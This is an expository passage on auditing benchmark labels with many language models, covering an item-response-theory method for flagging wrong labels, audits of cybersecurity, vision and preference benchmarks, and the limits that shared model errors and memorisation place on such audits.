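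In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to look for wrong labels in cybersecurity benchmarks, then had an automatic checker with web search review the suspect labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including several that test reward models and AI judges. 108 of the models were general language models, and Land and Bikel reviewed by hand the 27 questions on which all 108 had rejected the label.

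| Audit | Models that rejected the label | Questions reviewed | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel | All 108 | 27 | 22 wrong labels, 5 matters of taste |
| Bradley | At least 36 of 37 | 7 | 6 flawed questions |
| Berriche and colleagues | Most of 10 | 998 | 238 wrong labels, 653 correct ones |

Near-unanimity among many models seems much stronger evidence than a majority among ten. The subject probably matters too. Cybersecurity questions depend on specialised facts that change, so most models may share the same gap or outdated answer. By contrast, most of the 22 wrong labels that Land and Bikel found were on easy points. For instance, when a user asked how to make escargot, one benchmark's label marked a one-sentence summary as better than a full recipe.

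Unanimous rejection is rare, so Land and Bikel also looked at whether stronger models match a label more or less often than weaker ones. They describe each question with a curve:

probability that a model matches the label = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged the label if d = 0 fitted better, meaning that stronger models tended to reject it.

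The method flagged 874 questions. About 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving out matters of taste, 95% of the labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, so the judgements could share the models' biases. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted arguments for the existing label too readily. The method also needs many models. With only seven, its accuracy on the 100 most suspicious labels fell from 98% to 71%.

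Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for producing labels, or from older datasets that developers had copied without rechecking. In one copied question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The label gives the total as 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.

Wrong labels can also reveal which models have learned them. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspicious preference labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't determine which because the developers have not released its training data.

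The approach fails when the models share another source of error. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions that Land and Bikel had assumed were correctly labelled. Weak models answered these six almost at random, while strong models converged on the same plausible alternative. A wrong label produces the same pattern. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three disputed questions from the same benchmark. Only one had independent evidence of a wrong label. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

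In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found that three models jointly rejected 134 of the 1,500 labels in a benchmark of questions about images. But when two of the models both disagreed with a label, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. Their agreement could therefore reflect a shared mistake, so the researchers treat the 134 labels only as candidates for human review.

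Preference labels are even harder to check, because models may favour the same kinds of responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 human labels in the HH-RLHF test data to be wrong. Models from all three providers in the audit agreed on only 38 of them. Even those 38 could reflect a shared bias toward polished answers as well as mistakes by the raters.

It is also hard to be sure that a model has never seen the labels of a public benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes an audit of labels for the meanings of words in context. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their answers conflicted with the labels, and independent experts decided the disputed cases. The researchers reasoned that a model that had memorised the old labels should lose accuracy once the experts corrected them, and concluded that the leading models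 had not simply memorised them. But the experts saw only labels the panel disputed, so an error that all the panel's models had memorised would not have reached them. If the experts also checked a random sample of undisputed items, they might find such errors.
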